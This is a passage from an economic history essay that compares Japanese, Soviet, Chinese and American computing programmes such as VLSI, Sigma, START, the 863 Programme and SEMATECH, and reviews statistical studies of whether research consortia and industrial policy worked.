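The project's target was only partly known. IBM abandoned the Future System in 1975, before the Japanese project began, so the companies were competing against a machine that never appeared. They still knew that computers would need smaller circuits and purer silicon, whatever IBM did. But nobody was selling the chips they wanted to make, and Yasuo Tarui, who ran the shared laboratory, believed that Japan had overtaken IBM in electron-beam methods. The project was closer to the frontier than its reputation as a catch-up project suggests.

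This project put lasting pressure on foreign rivals because the companies sold products that used its technology. American chip makers complained that the subsidies were unfair, and in January 1980 MITI agreed to license the project's patents to American firms.

### Trade friction and the move to basic research

These complaints probably affected what MITI funded next. MIT Technology Review's account of Callon's book suggests that the Fifth Generation project appealed to the ministry partly because such futuristic research posed no immediate threat to American sales. *通商産業政策（1980～2000年）の概要 （9） 産業技術政策* (河村 and 武田, 2014), a summary of the ministry's official history, lends this some support. It quotes an advisory council member who said in 1996 that MITI had unconsciously avoided applied research for ten years because of foreign criticism, especially from the United States.

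If this is right, the success of a catch-up project made the next projects less commercial and so less threatening to foreign companies. Trade friction was only one reason for the change. MITI's 1980 policy statement had already concluded that the period of catching up was basically over.

The government also did not respond to the foreign programmes of the early 1980s by spending more across the board. The budget of MITI's main scheme for large technology projects peaked at ¥16.8 billion in fiscal 1981 and had fallen to about ¥11 billion by fiscal 1984, when the American, British and European programmes had all started. It then recovered to around ¥15 billion.

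### The supercomputer project

MITI started its supercomputer project, part of that scheme, in 1981. *Overview of scientific computing system*, a conference paper from the project's early years, gives a planned budget of ¥23 billion up to fiscal 1989. The goal was a machine to perform 10 billion arithmetic operations a second, or 10 gigaflops. This was about 20 times faster than existing supercomputers, according to *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops*.

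The planners had thus set a target speed without knowing how to build a machine that could reach it. They divided the research into circuits, computer architecture and software, and funded competing types of circuit. One used gallium arsenide, in which electrons move faster than in silicon. Another used Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work only at extremely low temperatures. *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project* (Fransman, 2009) explains that conventional designs seemed to be approaching their limits, while the alternatives were too uncertain for companies to fund adequately. It also lists competition with IBM as a motive.

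The companies struggled to cooperate. When engineers from NEC and Hitachi came to work at a Fujitsu site, Fujitsu barred them from the bus to the railway station in case they overheard trade secrets. Fujitsu was also required to give the two companies detailed information about one of its existing products but, in Callon's words, "ultimately could not bring itself to" share it.

Meanwhile, the companies developed supercomputers of their own. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists these peak speeds:

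| Announced | Machine | Peak speed (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1982 | Fujitsu VP-200 | 0.5 |
| August 1982 | Hitachi S-810 | 0.63 |
| April 1983 | NEC SX-2 | 1.3 |
| July 1987 | Hitachi S-820 | 3 |
| December 1988 | Fujitsu VP2000 series | 5 |

In April 1989 NEC announced the SX-3, with a peak of 22 gigaflops, more than twice the state project's target. All these machines used silicon chips. MITI had paid for research into alternatives because silicon seemed close to its limits, but silicon kept improving. Ordinary processors overtook the ones ICOT designed in a similar way.

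Six companies took part in the project, but only Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi went on developing and selling supercomputers. According to Netlib, an online archive of scientific computing, joint projects partly explain why the three companies' machines were so similar. This may be true of the later models, but the first three appeared within about two years of the project's start, so the companies must have designed them largely on their own.

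MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory also built SIGMA-1, an experimental machine that ran each instruction as soon as its data arrived. According to the IT History Society, it had 128 processors and a peak speed of 0.43 gigaflops, and reached 0.17 gigaflops in early tests. In the same year, 1987, Hitachi announced a commercial machine with seven times SIGMA-1's peak speed.

American concern about supercomputers lasted longer than the alarm over the Fifth Generation. It was first about Japan's plans, and an early article in the journal *Science*, *Japanese supercomputer technology*, warned that American military and economic research might come to depend on foreign machines. By the end of the decade, the concern was about actual products. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that NEC probably had the world's most powerful conventional supercomputer and that every Japanese sale was a loss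 for the American maker Cray. President George H. W. Bush was by then proposing a five-year, $638 million programme for supercomputing and communications. The companies' commercial machines had sustained American concern, and the state project deserves only a small and uncertain share of the credit.

A smaller public project was more clearly successful. The National Aerospace Laboratory, a government research body, worked with Fujitsu to build a parallel supercomputer called the Numerical Wind Tunnel, which began operating in January 1993, two months before the Fifth Generation project closed. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *【National Aerospace Laboratory of Japan】 Numerical Wind Tunnel*, it headed the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers from 1993 to 1995. The state led this frontier work, but the laboratory had used computers since the 1960s and planned to use this one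 itself, so it could tell Fujitsu which calculations the machine had to do well.

### Software and the Sigma project

*Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) showed that MITI's software projects had a poor record. American companies had already developed many of the tools and methods that Japan needed, but having a known target was not enough to make the planning succeed.

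| Project | Years | Funding (billion yen) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company | 1966–72 | 2 | Failed to produce a common programming language |
| Application packages | 1970–78 | 10 | Acquired 70 programs, with limited appeal |
| Software modules | 1973–76 | 3 | Little or nothing that customers wanted |
| Software production technology | 1976–81 | 7.5 | About 20 tools that did not spread |
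| Software maintenance | 1981–86 | 5 | Tools not good enough for wide distribution |

Cusumano blames poor planning, disagreements over goals and the difficulty of planning for technology that was still changing. The production technology project illustrates all three. Its members chose the programming language PL/I because it seemed more neutral than the alternatives, but it was hard to learn and never became a general standard. They also designed their tools for programs that ran in batches, just as programmers were moving to terminals where they could test and correct their work immediately.

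The most useful of the older projects was on recognising patterns such as Japanese characters, and cost about ¥22 billion between 1971 and 1980. Toshiba and Fujitsu used some of its technology in products, including machines that read addresses for the post office.

Sigma was meant to relieve a growing shortage of programmers. It ran from 1985 to 1990 with ¥25 billion from government and industry. Its planners wanted to spread existing methods rather than invent new ones. They specified a standard workstation running a version of Unix, a set of about 30 programming tools and a network through which companies could share software. They expected around 10,000 user sites. Nearly 200 companies took part, including the Japanese subsidiaries of IBM and AT&T.

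Cusumano, writing in October 1989, thought Sigma would probably help the industry because its goals were modest. He also saw risks. About a dozen manufacturers were writing their own versions of the operating system, and many already wanted to change the common specification. A company's managers could tell their programmers which computers to use, but Sigma's staff could not tell customers what to use.

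According to the trade journalist Conrad, Sigma's planning manager said that the companies had agreed on every specification and produced the system on time and within budget. Sigma still failed, and Ray reports that sales of the tools were negligible and that the company formed to market them could not cover its costs. The tools were no better than those of the big software houses, and customers had to change their hardware and software to use them. The project relied on computer makers to sell Sigma, although many had competing systems.

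Tech Monitor found some benefits from Sigma, including the electronics company Omron's entry into the workstation market. It also reported plans for a follow-up, Super Sigma, which would develop a simpler programming language and user interface. But Sigma's main goal depended on wide adoption, which it never achieved.

### Real World Computing

Real World Computing, which began in 1992, tried to avoid the Fifth Generation project's early commitment to one approach. Researchers would explore several ways for computers to handle incomplete and ambiguous information, as people do, and MITI would choose among them about halfway through. The programme did not plan to build even a prototype computer. MITI expected to pay about 90 percent of the cost. Ray gives the total as around 60 million yen, but presumably meant 60 billion, since 60 million would hardly have been enough to fund one laboratory.

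The new design addressed two criticisms of the Fifth Generation project, its single approach and its costly hardware, but the programme still had no customer. It ran for its planned ten years. Its best-known product was SCore, software that made a group of ordinary computers work as one parallel machine. SCore was useful but fell far short of the original aim of computing with human-like intuition.

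Companies had grown less interested in joint research by then. 河村 and 武田 cite a 1999 survey in which many firms that had taken part in national projects said they would much rather have subsidies. MITI itself had suggested in a 1993 policy document that joint research might discourage companies from developing original technology.

### Soviet copies of IBM and the START project

Reliable budget figures for the Soviet and Chinese programmes are scarce, and more is known about what they built than about why their leaders made each decision. These programmes are therefore weaker evidence than the Japanese cases.

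In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build computers compatible with IBM's 360 series, in cooperation with its Eastern European allies. Soviet engineers had already designed capable machines, notably the BESM-6, but different models could not run the same programs, and there was little software. Copying IBM's design could give the country access to a large stock of existing programs. Sergei Lebedev, who had led the BESM-6 project, opposed the decision.

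The first machines of this family, the Unified System, went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had moved on to the 370. Factories in the Soviet bloc eventually built thousands of them, and later models copied the 370. The programme achieved one of its aims, which was to give Soviet ministries and factories a standard computer, but it did not close the gap with IBM.

Japan chose IBM compatibility at almost the same time as the Soviet Union, and its companies did catch up with the 370. They benefited from competing with one another and from business links with American firms, and their customers could buy from IBM if the Japanese product was not good enough. Soviet factories faced no such competition, and Western export controls restricted their access to chips and manufacturing equipment. Both governments had picked the same known target, so knowing the target cannot explain the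 difference in results.

START, the Soviet answer to the Fifth Generation project, was much smaller. It began in 1985 as a research group with a three-year term, an unusual arrangement in the Soviet Union. Vadim Kotov of the Academy of Sciences in Novosibirsk led it, and other teams worked in Moscow and Estonia. The researchers developed Kronos, a family of processors designed around the programming language Modula-2, and a parallel computer called MARS-M.

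The START group dissolved on schedule in 1988, and no successor took up its goal. Like the Fifth Generation project, START had produced working prototypes, but no manufacturer had a reason to turn them into products, and Soviet industry did not put them into large-scale production. The economic crisis that followed would have made a successor difficult in any case.

### China's 863 Programme

China's 863 Programme takes its name from March 1986, when four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, urging the government to keep up with foreign technological advances. Computing was one of the programme's fields and included a theme on intelligent computers, which reflected the excitement about Japan's project.

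By about 1990 the leaders of this theme had chosen to build conventional parallel computers rather than special machines for AI. The usual explanation is that China had little money, the Japanese machines had no obvious users outside research, and engineers could now buy fast processors and use Unix, for which plenty of software existed. China also needed powerful computers for work such as weather forecasting and oil exploration, and foreign governments restricted their export.

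China's National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems, founded in 1990 and led by Li Guojie, completed the first Dawning computer in 1993. It used several commercial processors that shared one memory. A larger parallel machine, the Dawning 1000, followed in 1995, and a company was set up to sell the computers. In 2004 a Dawning machine ranked tenth in the world on the TOP500 list, and in 2010 another ranked second.

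This success came after the managers changed the original plan. The Chinese managers kept the word "intelligent" in the centre's name but dropped the attempt to build a new kind of AI computer. DARPA's managers had made a similar move from machine intelligence to fast calculation a few years earlier. Both countries kept funding the work after dropping the first goal. The change turned a frontier project into a catch-up project, and the Chinese could make it with little wasted work because they had not yet spent years building their own hardware.

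### Where the simple lesson fails

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Programme | Known target? | Approaches | Rival makers? | Buyer for the result | Total budget | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI, 1976–80 | Largely | Several | Yes | The companies themselves | ¥70–72 billion | Commercial chips |
| Supercomputer, 1981–89 | Speed only | Several | Yes | None committed | ¥23 billion planned | Companies sold their own designs |
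| Sigma, 1985–90 | Yes | One standard | Yes | None committed | ¥25 billion | A company with negligible sales |
| Real World Computing, from 1992 | No | Several | Yes | None committed | Probably about ¥60 billion planned | Software for linked computers |
| Soviet IBM copies, from the late 1960s | Yes | One | Hardly any | State bodies with little choice | No reliable figure | Copies of newer IBM models |
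| START, 1985–88 | No | Several | No | None committed | No reliable figure | No large-scale production |
| 863 computers, from 1987 | Only after the change of plan | One main line after the change | Few | Research bodies and industry | No reliable figure | The Dawning line |

The part of the lesson about frontier goals holds up fairly well. The Fifth Generation project and START both stalled, and China did better after giving up its frontier goal. The Numerical Wind Tunnel is the clearest exception.

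The half of the claim about catching up is much weaker. Sigma failed even though its designers knew what a Unix workstation was. The Soviet Union copied a known design for two decades without catching up. Catch-up projects have also failed outside computing. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, describes Japan's attempt to build a passenger aircraft, the YS-11. Other countries already made such aircraft, and the Japanese one flew successfully in 1962. But the state-backed company that ran the project paid its six manufacturers their costs plus a profit, so they had no reason to save money or find out what airlines wanted. By March 1970 the company had accumulated losses of ¥8.6 billion, and it lost another ¥14.5 billion the following year.

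Shimamoto contrasts this with the mainframe industry, where manufacturers resisted MITI's plans to combine them. They cooperated in development and sales but competed in production, and he thinks the policy worked because of this accidental compromise.

Demanding buyers and rival producers explain more of these cases than having a known target does. The VLSI companies needed the chips for their own products and were competing to sell them. The aerospace laboratory and the post office wanted particular machines and could tell whether they worked. The US Navy's expert systems had succeeded for a similar reason. Sigma had rival producers but no committed buyer, while the Soviet computer industry had buyers who could not buy from anyone else.

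This explanation is open to doubt because, with so few cases, it is easy to find some factor after the fact that separates the successes from the failures. A committed buyer may also be a sign that a technology is nearly ready, rather than the cause of its success. Funding several approaches was not enough to save START or to turn the supercomputer project's exotic circuits into products.

### Democracies and party-states

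The cases offer little support for the idea that party-states pursue long-term technological goals more steadily than democracies. Democratic Japan kept to its Fifth Generation plan for a decade, while China changed course within about four years and the Soviet Union ended START after three. China's flexibility may have had more to do with timing than with its form of government, since it started later than Japan and could learn from Japan's difficulties without going through them itself.

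Central planning kept out the competition that helped Japan, so the contrast between Soviet and Japanese mainframes looks more like an effect of the political system. But export controls and a weaker electronics industry also held the Soviet Union back. China was also a party-state, yet its computer builders benefited from access to commercial processors and, later, from paying customers. Markets and foreign technology therefore seem to matter more than whether a country holds elections, although governments partly decide how much access their companies have to both.

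The cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent trials. The VLSI project inspired the organisation of the Fifth Generation project, which in turn influenced START and the 863 Programme. Historians also tend to choose famous successes and failures. MIT Technology Review criticised Callon for treating the failure of a few high-technology consortia as the failure of Japanese industrial policy in general, when MITI had done useful work in less advanced industries. Even among large technology projects, the well-known ones are a small minority. MITI's main scheme alone ran 31 between 1966 and 1993, on subjects from desalination to deep-sea mining.

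## Statistical studies of research consortia and industrial policy

Case histories cannot show how much difference public money made, because a project such as VLSI cannot be rerun without its subsidy. Economists have therefore compared many firms or industries that received different amounts of support. Their results are averages, so they depend less on a few famous successes and failures.

### The selection problem

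Because ministries choose whom to help and firms decide whether to take part, the effect of government support is harder to measure than it would be if governments assigned support by lottery.

This selection distorted the Japanese evidence in both directions. Much of the general support for industry went to sectors that would probably have grown slowly even if the help did some good, which makes the policy look worse than it was. The research consortia look better than they were because they attracted firms that were already good at research and would have produced more inventions than others anyway.

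### Support for whole industries

*Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993; journal version 1996) tested the belief that the Japanese government had picked winners. In a later article for The Hill, Beason listed the four kinds of support he and Weinstein had measured: cheap government loans, direct subsidies, tariff protection and tax relief.

The two economists compared each industry's support with the average across industries. This was a sensible measure, because support draws workers and capital into an industry only if other industries get less support. They then checked whether better-supported industries later had faster productivity growth, meaning output growth beyond what extra labour and capital could explain.

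In "Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955–1990)", Richard Beason and David Weinstein found that a disproportionate share of government support went to slow-growing industries and to industries that gained nothing from operating on a larger scale. Workers and capital did move towards the favoured industries, but they found no sign that productivity rose as a result.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the government mainly backed growing industries. It is weaker evidence that the support failed, because an industry in long decline would probably have had poor productivity growth anyway. Industry averages could also easily obscure a successful computer project, because computer makers belonged to electrical machinery, along with makers of motors and household appliances.

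Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, repeated the test for the 1990s with 20 industries and again found no robust link between support and productivity. But in such a small sample, a single industry can change the result. When he left out mining, which had received very large tax breaks, tax relief appeared to raise productivity. He suspected a flaw in the data, because the tax office reported several kinds of machinery together. Fast-growing electrical machinery may therefore have appeared to receive relief that went to declining general machinery. When he also removed all the machinery industries, the link disappeared.

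### What consortium members thought

*Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, by Mariko Sakakibara (not the Sakakibara who studied the VLSI project), reviews the evidence on research consortia. She compiled a list of 237 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 participating companies. For a survey published in 1997, she collected 398 responses from senior research managers at participating companies.

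The managers thought the consortia had been modestly successful but did not consider them critical to their companies' competitive position. They mentioned benefits such as training researchers and making their companies more aware of research, but not new products. Sakakibara also found no clear link between the existence of consortia and the competitiveness of an industry.

Managers have some reason to praise a scheme that subsidises them, so their lukewarm answers are fairly convincing. The answers also match what Tick, and Odagiri and colleagues, said about training and shared knowledge in the Fifth Generation project. But the managers could only guess what their companies would have done without the consortium, and some commercial benefits may have come later.

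### Patents before, during and after a consortium

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) compared firms on a less subjective measure, the number of patents they obtained relative to their research spending. According to Sakakibara's review, joining one more consortium a year raised this measure of research productivity by 4 to 8 percent.

Branstetter and Sakakibara's next study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), followed patents in the fields that each consortium targeted. They collected data on consortia formed between 1980 and 1992 and could match about 145 of them to data on firms. Officials at the Japanese patent office helped them match each consortium's goals to patent categories. The researchers then compared members with similar firms that had not joined. For example, if members' patents rise from 10 to 15 a year while similar non-members'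 patents rise from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is two extra patents a year, because members would probably have gained the other three anyway.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how strict the comparison was. In a version that adjusted for each firm's earlier patents, members filed about 60 percent more applications than non-members in the year a consortium began. The consortium's research had barely started by then, so it can hardly explain such a large gap. More likely, many firms joined because they were already expanding their work in the field.

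A stricter analysis also controlled for permanent differences between firms, and the estimated effect fell to about 5 percent. This figure is more believable but may still be too high. Firms told the researchers that they often ran their own parallel projects when a consortium's technology looked commercially promising. The data did not include this extra spending, which may account for some of the additional patents.

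The members' advantage in patenting shrank between about the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew sharply. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their research. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that firms held back useful discoveries until the consortium ended and they could patent them for themselves. Alternatively, the firms may have needed those years to develop what they had learned.

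The study's list of consortia was nearly complete, so it should include the Fifth Generation project, but the study reports only averages. The average consortium cost about ¥9.6 billion at 1990 prices, less than a fifth of what the Fifth Generation project cost, so the results may be of little use for judging a project of that size.

### Which designs worked

Branstetter and Sakakibara used the same data to compare a firm's performance in different consortia, which removes much of the selection problem.

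| Feature of the consortium | Link with members' patents |
|---|---|
| Members hold patents in similar fields | Clearly positive |
| Research is more basic | Clearly positive, but known for only 53 consortia |
| Members sell competing products | Usually negative, but not in every test |
| Research is centralised | No clear effect |
| Budget is larger | Small or no effect |

Firms with similar technology can presumably make better use of each other's results. But when competitors all learn to make a product more cheaply, they may have to pass the saving on to their customers, so each has less reason to put effort into the joint research.

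The finding on competition seems to conflict with the histories of the VLSI project and the mainframe industry, where rivalry between producers helped. Both can be true if rivalry makes firms worse at inventing together but better at turning inventions into products, because patents measure only the inventions. The finding on basic research has the same limit. The Fifth Generation project did well by scientific standards and badly by commercial ones, but it would have counted as a success in a study of patents if its members had patented enough.

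The weak effect of budgets suggests that a government cannot rescue a badly designed consortium by spending more on it. But the researchers did not know how each consortium divided its money, so they assumed it was split equally across firms and years. Measurement errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

Sakakibara reports similar results for American consortia supported by the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program. In both countries, the firms that did the most research tended to gain the most.

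### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH with government support in 1987, partly to imitate the VLSI project. SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half of it through DARPA. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. About 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies, an arrangement similar to ICOT's.

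SEMATECH worked on methods and equipment for making chips, such as ways of drawing finer circuits. It did not design chips and was not allowed to sell them. Only American-owned firms could join, and it turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988.

The consortium's managers quickly changed direction, raising spending on projects with equipment makers from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium now gave grants to suppliers instead of developing advanced production methods. Intel was happier. It contributed about $17 million a year and believed that it saved $200–300 million through better production.

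The American chip industry recovered after SEMATECH began, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) therefore asked the narrower question of whether membership changed firms' behavior.

They considered two ways it might affect its members' research spending. Spending should rise if members committed themselves to research that benefited the whole industry, which each would otherwise have left to the others. It should fall if members shared work that they had been duplicating. For example, if 14 firms each spend $10 million testing the same machine, one joint test can save them up to $130 million.

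The two economists had data on 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. The table shows average research spending as a share of sales.

| Firms | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

SEMATECH members and non-members both increased their research spending, but non-members increased theirs far more, partly because newer firms did more research than the ones they replaced. After allowing for such differences, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced a firm's research spending by an amount equal to about 1.4 percent of its sales, or roughly $300 million a year across the members in their sample. They concluded that SEMATECH had mainly helped firms avoid duplicating research. Members had been more profitable than non-members even before SEMATECH, and the estimates suggest that membership widened their lead. The estimates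 for investment and productivity were too imprecise to show whether membership affected either.

The sample was a serious weakness because it included only six of the 14 members. It was limited to firms whose main business was chips, which excluded companies such as IBM and AT&T.

### Problems with the SEMATECH estimate

For *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on two sets of estimates, and one estimated reduction of about 1 percentage point was close to zero when Flamm and Wang recalculated it. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make or design chips.

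Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable firms, added others and extended the data to 1998. The estimate became less precise, although these changes should have made it more so, and it varied considerably with the choice of firms and method. They still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The $300 million figure is therefore best treated as a rough guess.

Flamm and Wang also disputed what a reduction would mean. Irwin and Klenow had argued that a consortium that only avoids duplication needs no subsidy, because firms have every reason to do that on their own. Flamm and Wang replied that an invention may be worth much more to society than to the firm that pays for it, even if nobody copies it.

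Sharing can also lead to more research. Suppose two firms each need the same $30 million of preliminary work before a $20 million project of their own, and each project would earn $40 million. Alone, each firm would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes $5 million, so both projects go ahead.

The most persuasive evidence that SEMATECH was useful comes from what companies did rather than from the estimates. After government funding ended in 1996, the members kept paying, and paid more than they had before. Foreign companies later joined as well. SEMATECH did much better at drawing in private money than the Fifth Generation project, whose companies did not take over its work when MITI withdrew.

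### Newer studies of industrial policy

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, argue that the older research was "largely correlational" and hard to interpret. It could show that supported industries did badly, for example, but not whether they would have done worse without support. They find that recent studies, which take more care over cause and effect, are generally more favourable to industrial policy.

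South Korea promoted heavy and chemical industries in the 1970s. Output in the targeted industries grew by more than 100 percent relative to other manufacturing, and output per worker was more than 15 percent higher. Output per worker can rise simply because workers get more machines, and Beason and Weinstein's measure excluded such gains, so the Korean results do not directly contradict theirs. South Korea was also catching up in industries that other countries had already mastered, so its success is weak evidence about frontier projects.

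Here too, the design of a policy may matter more than its size. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015) criticises earlier tests for ignoring how governments designed their support. One of those tests found that productivity grew faster in Turkish industries without tariff protection. Using data on medium-sized and large Chinese firms from 1998 to 2007, the paper finds that subsidies and tax breaks were associated with faster productivity growth when they went to competitive industries or were spread across many firms. Chinese officials did not choose firms at random, so differences between the firms may explain some of this association. But the result is consistent with the contrast between Japanese and Soviet mainframes, and suggests that a party-state can also get better results from support that preserves competition.

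Research on recent chip subsidies is less settled. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a presentation of work by Goldberg, uses an economic model of the industry to examine whether chip makers reduce their costs as they gain experience, and whether firms in other countries learn from them. Researchers are still working out how this learning crosses borders. If much of it does, a government that subsidises chips also helps its rivals, which would make the subsidy less useful in a race, though possibly better for the world.

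### Whether public money adds to private research

Firms that receive public money for research may do work they would not otherwise have done, or they may cut their own research spending. Branstetter and Sakakibara found that frequent members of Japanese consortia increased their research spending. Members of SEMATECH, by contrast, probably reduced theirs.

Sakakibara's work offers a possible explanation. Firms with different kinds of knowledge join a consortium mainly to learn from one another, and they spend more on their own research to make use of what they learn. Firms with similar abilities join mainly to share costs, so they can spend less. SEMATECH was closer to a cost-sharing consortium, since all its members made chips.

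Designing a consortium is difficult partly because members with similar technology may spend less of their own money but get better results from it. These members also produced more patents, so a fall in private spending is not always a sign of waste.

The Japanese studies cannot fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of cooperation. After the 1961 law, the government greatly reduced research subsidies to single companies, and a firm that wanted a large subsidy had to join a consortium. The subsidies were also small compared with what companies themselves spent. According to the Cato Institute's *Japanese Technology Policy*, the Japanese government paid for less than 2 percent of research in private companies in 1989, while the American government paid for 28.4 percent. Japanese subsidies could not have replaced much private research, and by this measure American industry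 depended more on the state.

### What the studies reveal about race pressure

None of these studies was designed to measure race pressure. A firm can obtain more patents or become more productive without worrying about a rival. A proper test would compare rivals' spending before and after a programme was announced, but the consortium data cover firms from only one country, and the rivals that worried governments were foreign.

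Branstetter and Sakakibara found that after a consortium began, non-members also filed more patents in its field, reaching more than twice the earlier level by the eighth year. The non-members may have feared falling behind, but they may also have learned from the members' results, or the government may have chosen fields that were already growing.

The SEMATECH estimate has a similar ambiguity. Irwin and Klenow measured only the gap in research spending between members and non-members, so part of the members' apparent saving could be an increase by non-members trying to keep up with the consortium.

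Stock prices suggest that investors did not expect SEMATECH to harm American firms outside the consortium. Flamm and Wang describe a study by Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. The shares of members that both made and used chips rose strongly, while those of members that only made chips hardly moved. Non-members' shares also seemed to rise slightly.

The sequence of programmes is the clearest sign of sustained pressure. The VLSI project helped inspire SEMATECH, which, according to Flamm and Wang, greatly influenced a new generation of Japanese chip consortia in the mid-1990s. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, gives more weight to Japan's own memory of the VLSI project, whose success officials hoped to repeat when Japanese chip makers were in a slump.

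They did not succeed. One of the new projects produced 246 patent applications but won little appreciation from the industry. Two later consortia, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building but did almost the same research on insulating materials, because their researchers mostly heard about each other's results at public meetings. Governments kept responding to each other over chips for about twenty years, far longer than they did over the Fifth Generation project. Chip makers competed for the same customers throughout that time, which probably did more to keep the programmes coming than any government's plan.

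## Results of the US computer industry over the same years

Competition for customers drove American computing from 1982 to 2000, without a national plan for the industry. By 1996 American firms were selling $111 billion of computers and office equipment a year, $68 billion of semiconductors, $65 billion of communications equipment and $36 billion of packaged software, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. In 1995 the United States had 96 million computers, more than five times as many as Japan, with about twice Japan's population.

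### Faster processors every year

The microprocessor, which puts a complete processor on one chip, made most of these products possible. According to *Computer Architecture* (2012), a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, processor performance grew by about 25 percent a year until the mid-1980s and by about 52 percent a year from then until 2003. Hennessy and Patterson measured performance by comparing leading machines' results on standard test programs with those of the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer from Digital Equipment.

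| Year | Maker | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Digital | 5 |
| 1987 | Sun | 9 |
| 1989 | MIPS | 18 |
| 1990 | IBM | 24 |
| 1991 | Hewlett-Packard | 51 |
| 1993 | IBM | 117 |
| 1996 | Digital | 481 |
| 2000 | Intel | 1,779 |

At 52 percent growth a year, processor speed increases more than fivefold in four years. An engineer who took four years to match the best processor on sale when the work began would therefore finish with one less than a fifth as fast as the newest competitor. ICOT faced this problem with its custom processors, as did every private company that designed its own.

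Part of the gain came from smaller and faster transistors. The rest came from a new style of design called RISC (reduced instruction set computer), which gave processors simpler instructions so they could work on several at once. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that by 2003 the best processors were 7.5 times faster than better manufacturing and circuits alone would have made them. Both had led RISC research, so they had some reason to emphasise design, but the measured speeds don't depend on their explanation.

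New companies could enter this race fairly cheaply. Programmers had largely stopped writing in languages specific to one processor, and the Unix operating system ran on machines from many makers, so customers could switch to a new processor without discarding all their old programs. Sun, founded in 1982, sold Unix workstations, powerful computers for a single engineer or scientist. Established makers had to respond. Digital replaced its VAX design, which could not keep up, while Intel kept its old instructions but built chips that translated them internally into simpler ones.

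Making the fastest chip did not guarantee a company's survival. Digital made the machine the textbook chose for each year from 1994 to 1999, yet the personal computer maker Compaq bought the company in 1998. Most customers wanted a cheap machine that ran the software they already had.

### Personal computers, software and research budgets

IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system. Other manufacturers could buy both and were soon selling compatible machines. IBM had set the standard but could no longer control how fast it advanced, and in 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did.

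After that, separate companies competed to supply processors, complete machines, software and networks, and each group put pressure on the others. New versions of word processors and spreadsheets ran slowly on old machines, so customers bought faster ones. Software companies then used the extra speed to add features that slowed the machines down again. Packaged software cost almost nothing to copy, so a company with many customers could spread the cost of the next version over all of them. Netscape released its web browser in 1994, and Microsoft released a competing one within a year.

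Chip makers had another reason to keep investing. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) note in *Strategy and Circumstance* that the American chip industry earned lower profits than the average for American manufacturing. It prospered through growth, which constantly required new factories and research.

The National Research Council gives research and development budgets for three industries, though the years differ. The amounts in the last column are calculated from each total and its federal share.

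| Industry | Years | Total ($ billion) | Paid by companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and office equipment | 1975 to 1979 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 1.7 to 3.0 |
| Electronic components, including chips | 1972 to 1990 | 0.3 to 4.0 | 0.2 to 3.6 |
| Communications equipment | 1985 to 1990 | 9.4 to 5.9 | 5.2 to 3.6 |

Component makers increased their own spending more than fivefold after inflation, as we would expect under sustained pressure, since no ministry required them to contribute. But spending in communications fell, and by 1992 computing companies were also restructuring and cutting research. Commercial competition raised budgets while sales were growing and companies had enough profit to spend more. In a downturn, American chip makers cut investment and laid off workers, then ran short of capacity when demand returned.

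### Why Japan's lead in memory did not last

Those cuts gave Japanese firms an opening in DRAM, the standard memory chip. American companies' peak share of the market fell from 95 percent for the first generation of these chips, which held about a thousand bits each, to 59 percent for the 16K generation, 29 percent for 64K and 2 percent for the 4-megabit chips of about 1990. These figures leave out IBM and AT&T, which made large numbers of chips for their own use.

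Langlois and Steinmueller explain the change mainly by company finance, customers and design choices. Japanese chip makers belonged to large electronics firms that could move money from other divisions and keep building factories in a recession. For the 64K chip, the Japanese firms enlarged a design that already worked, while American firms tried radical new designs and had trouble producing them. Japanese firms had also spent years making low-power chips for pocket calculators using CMOS, a technology that later became the cheapest for almost every use. The VLSI project may have helped, but these advantages would have existed without it.

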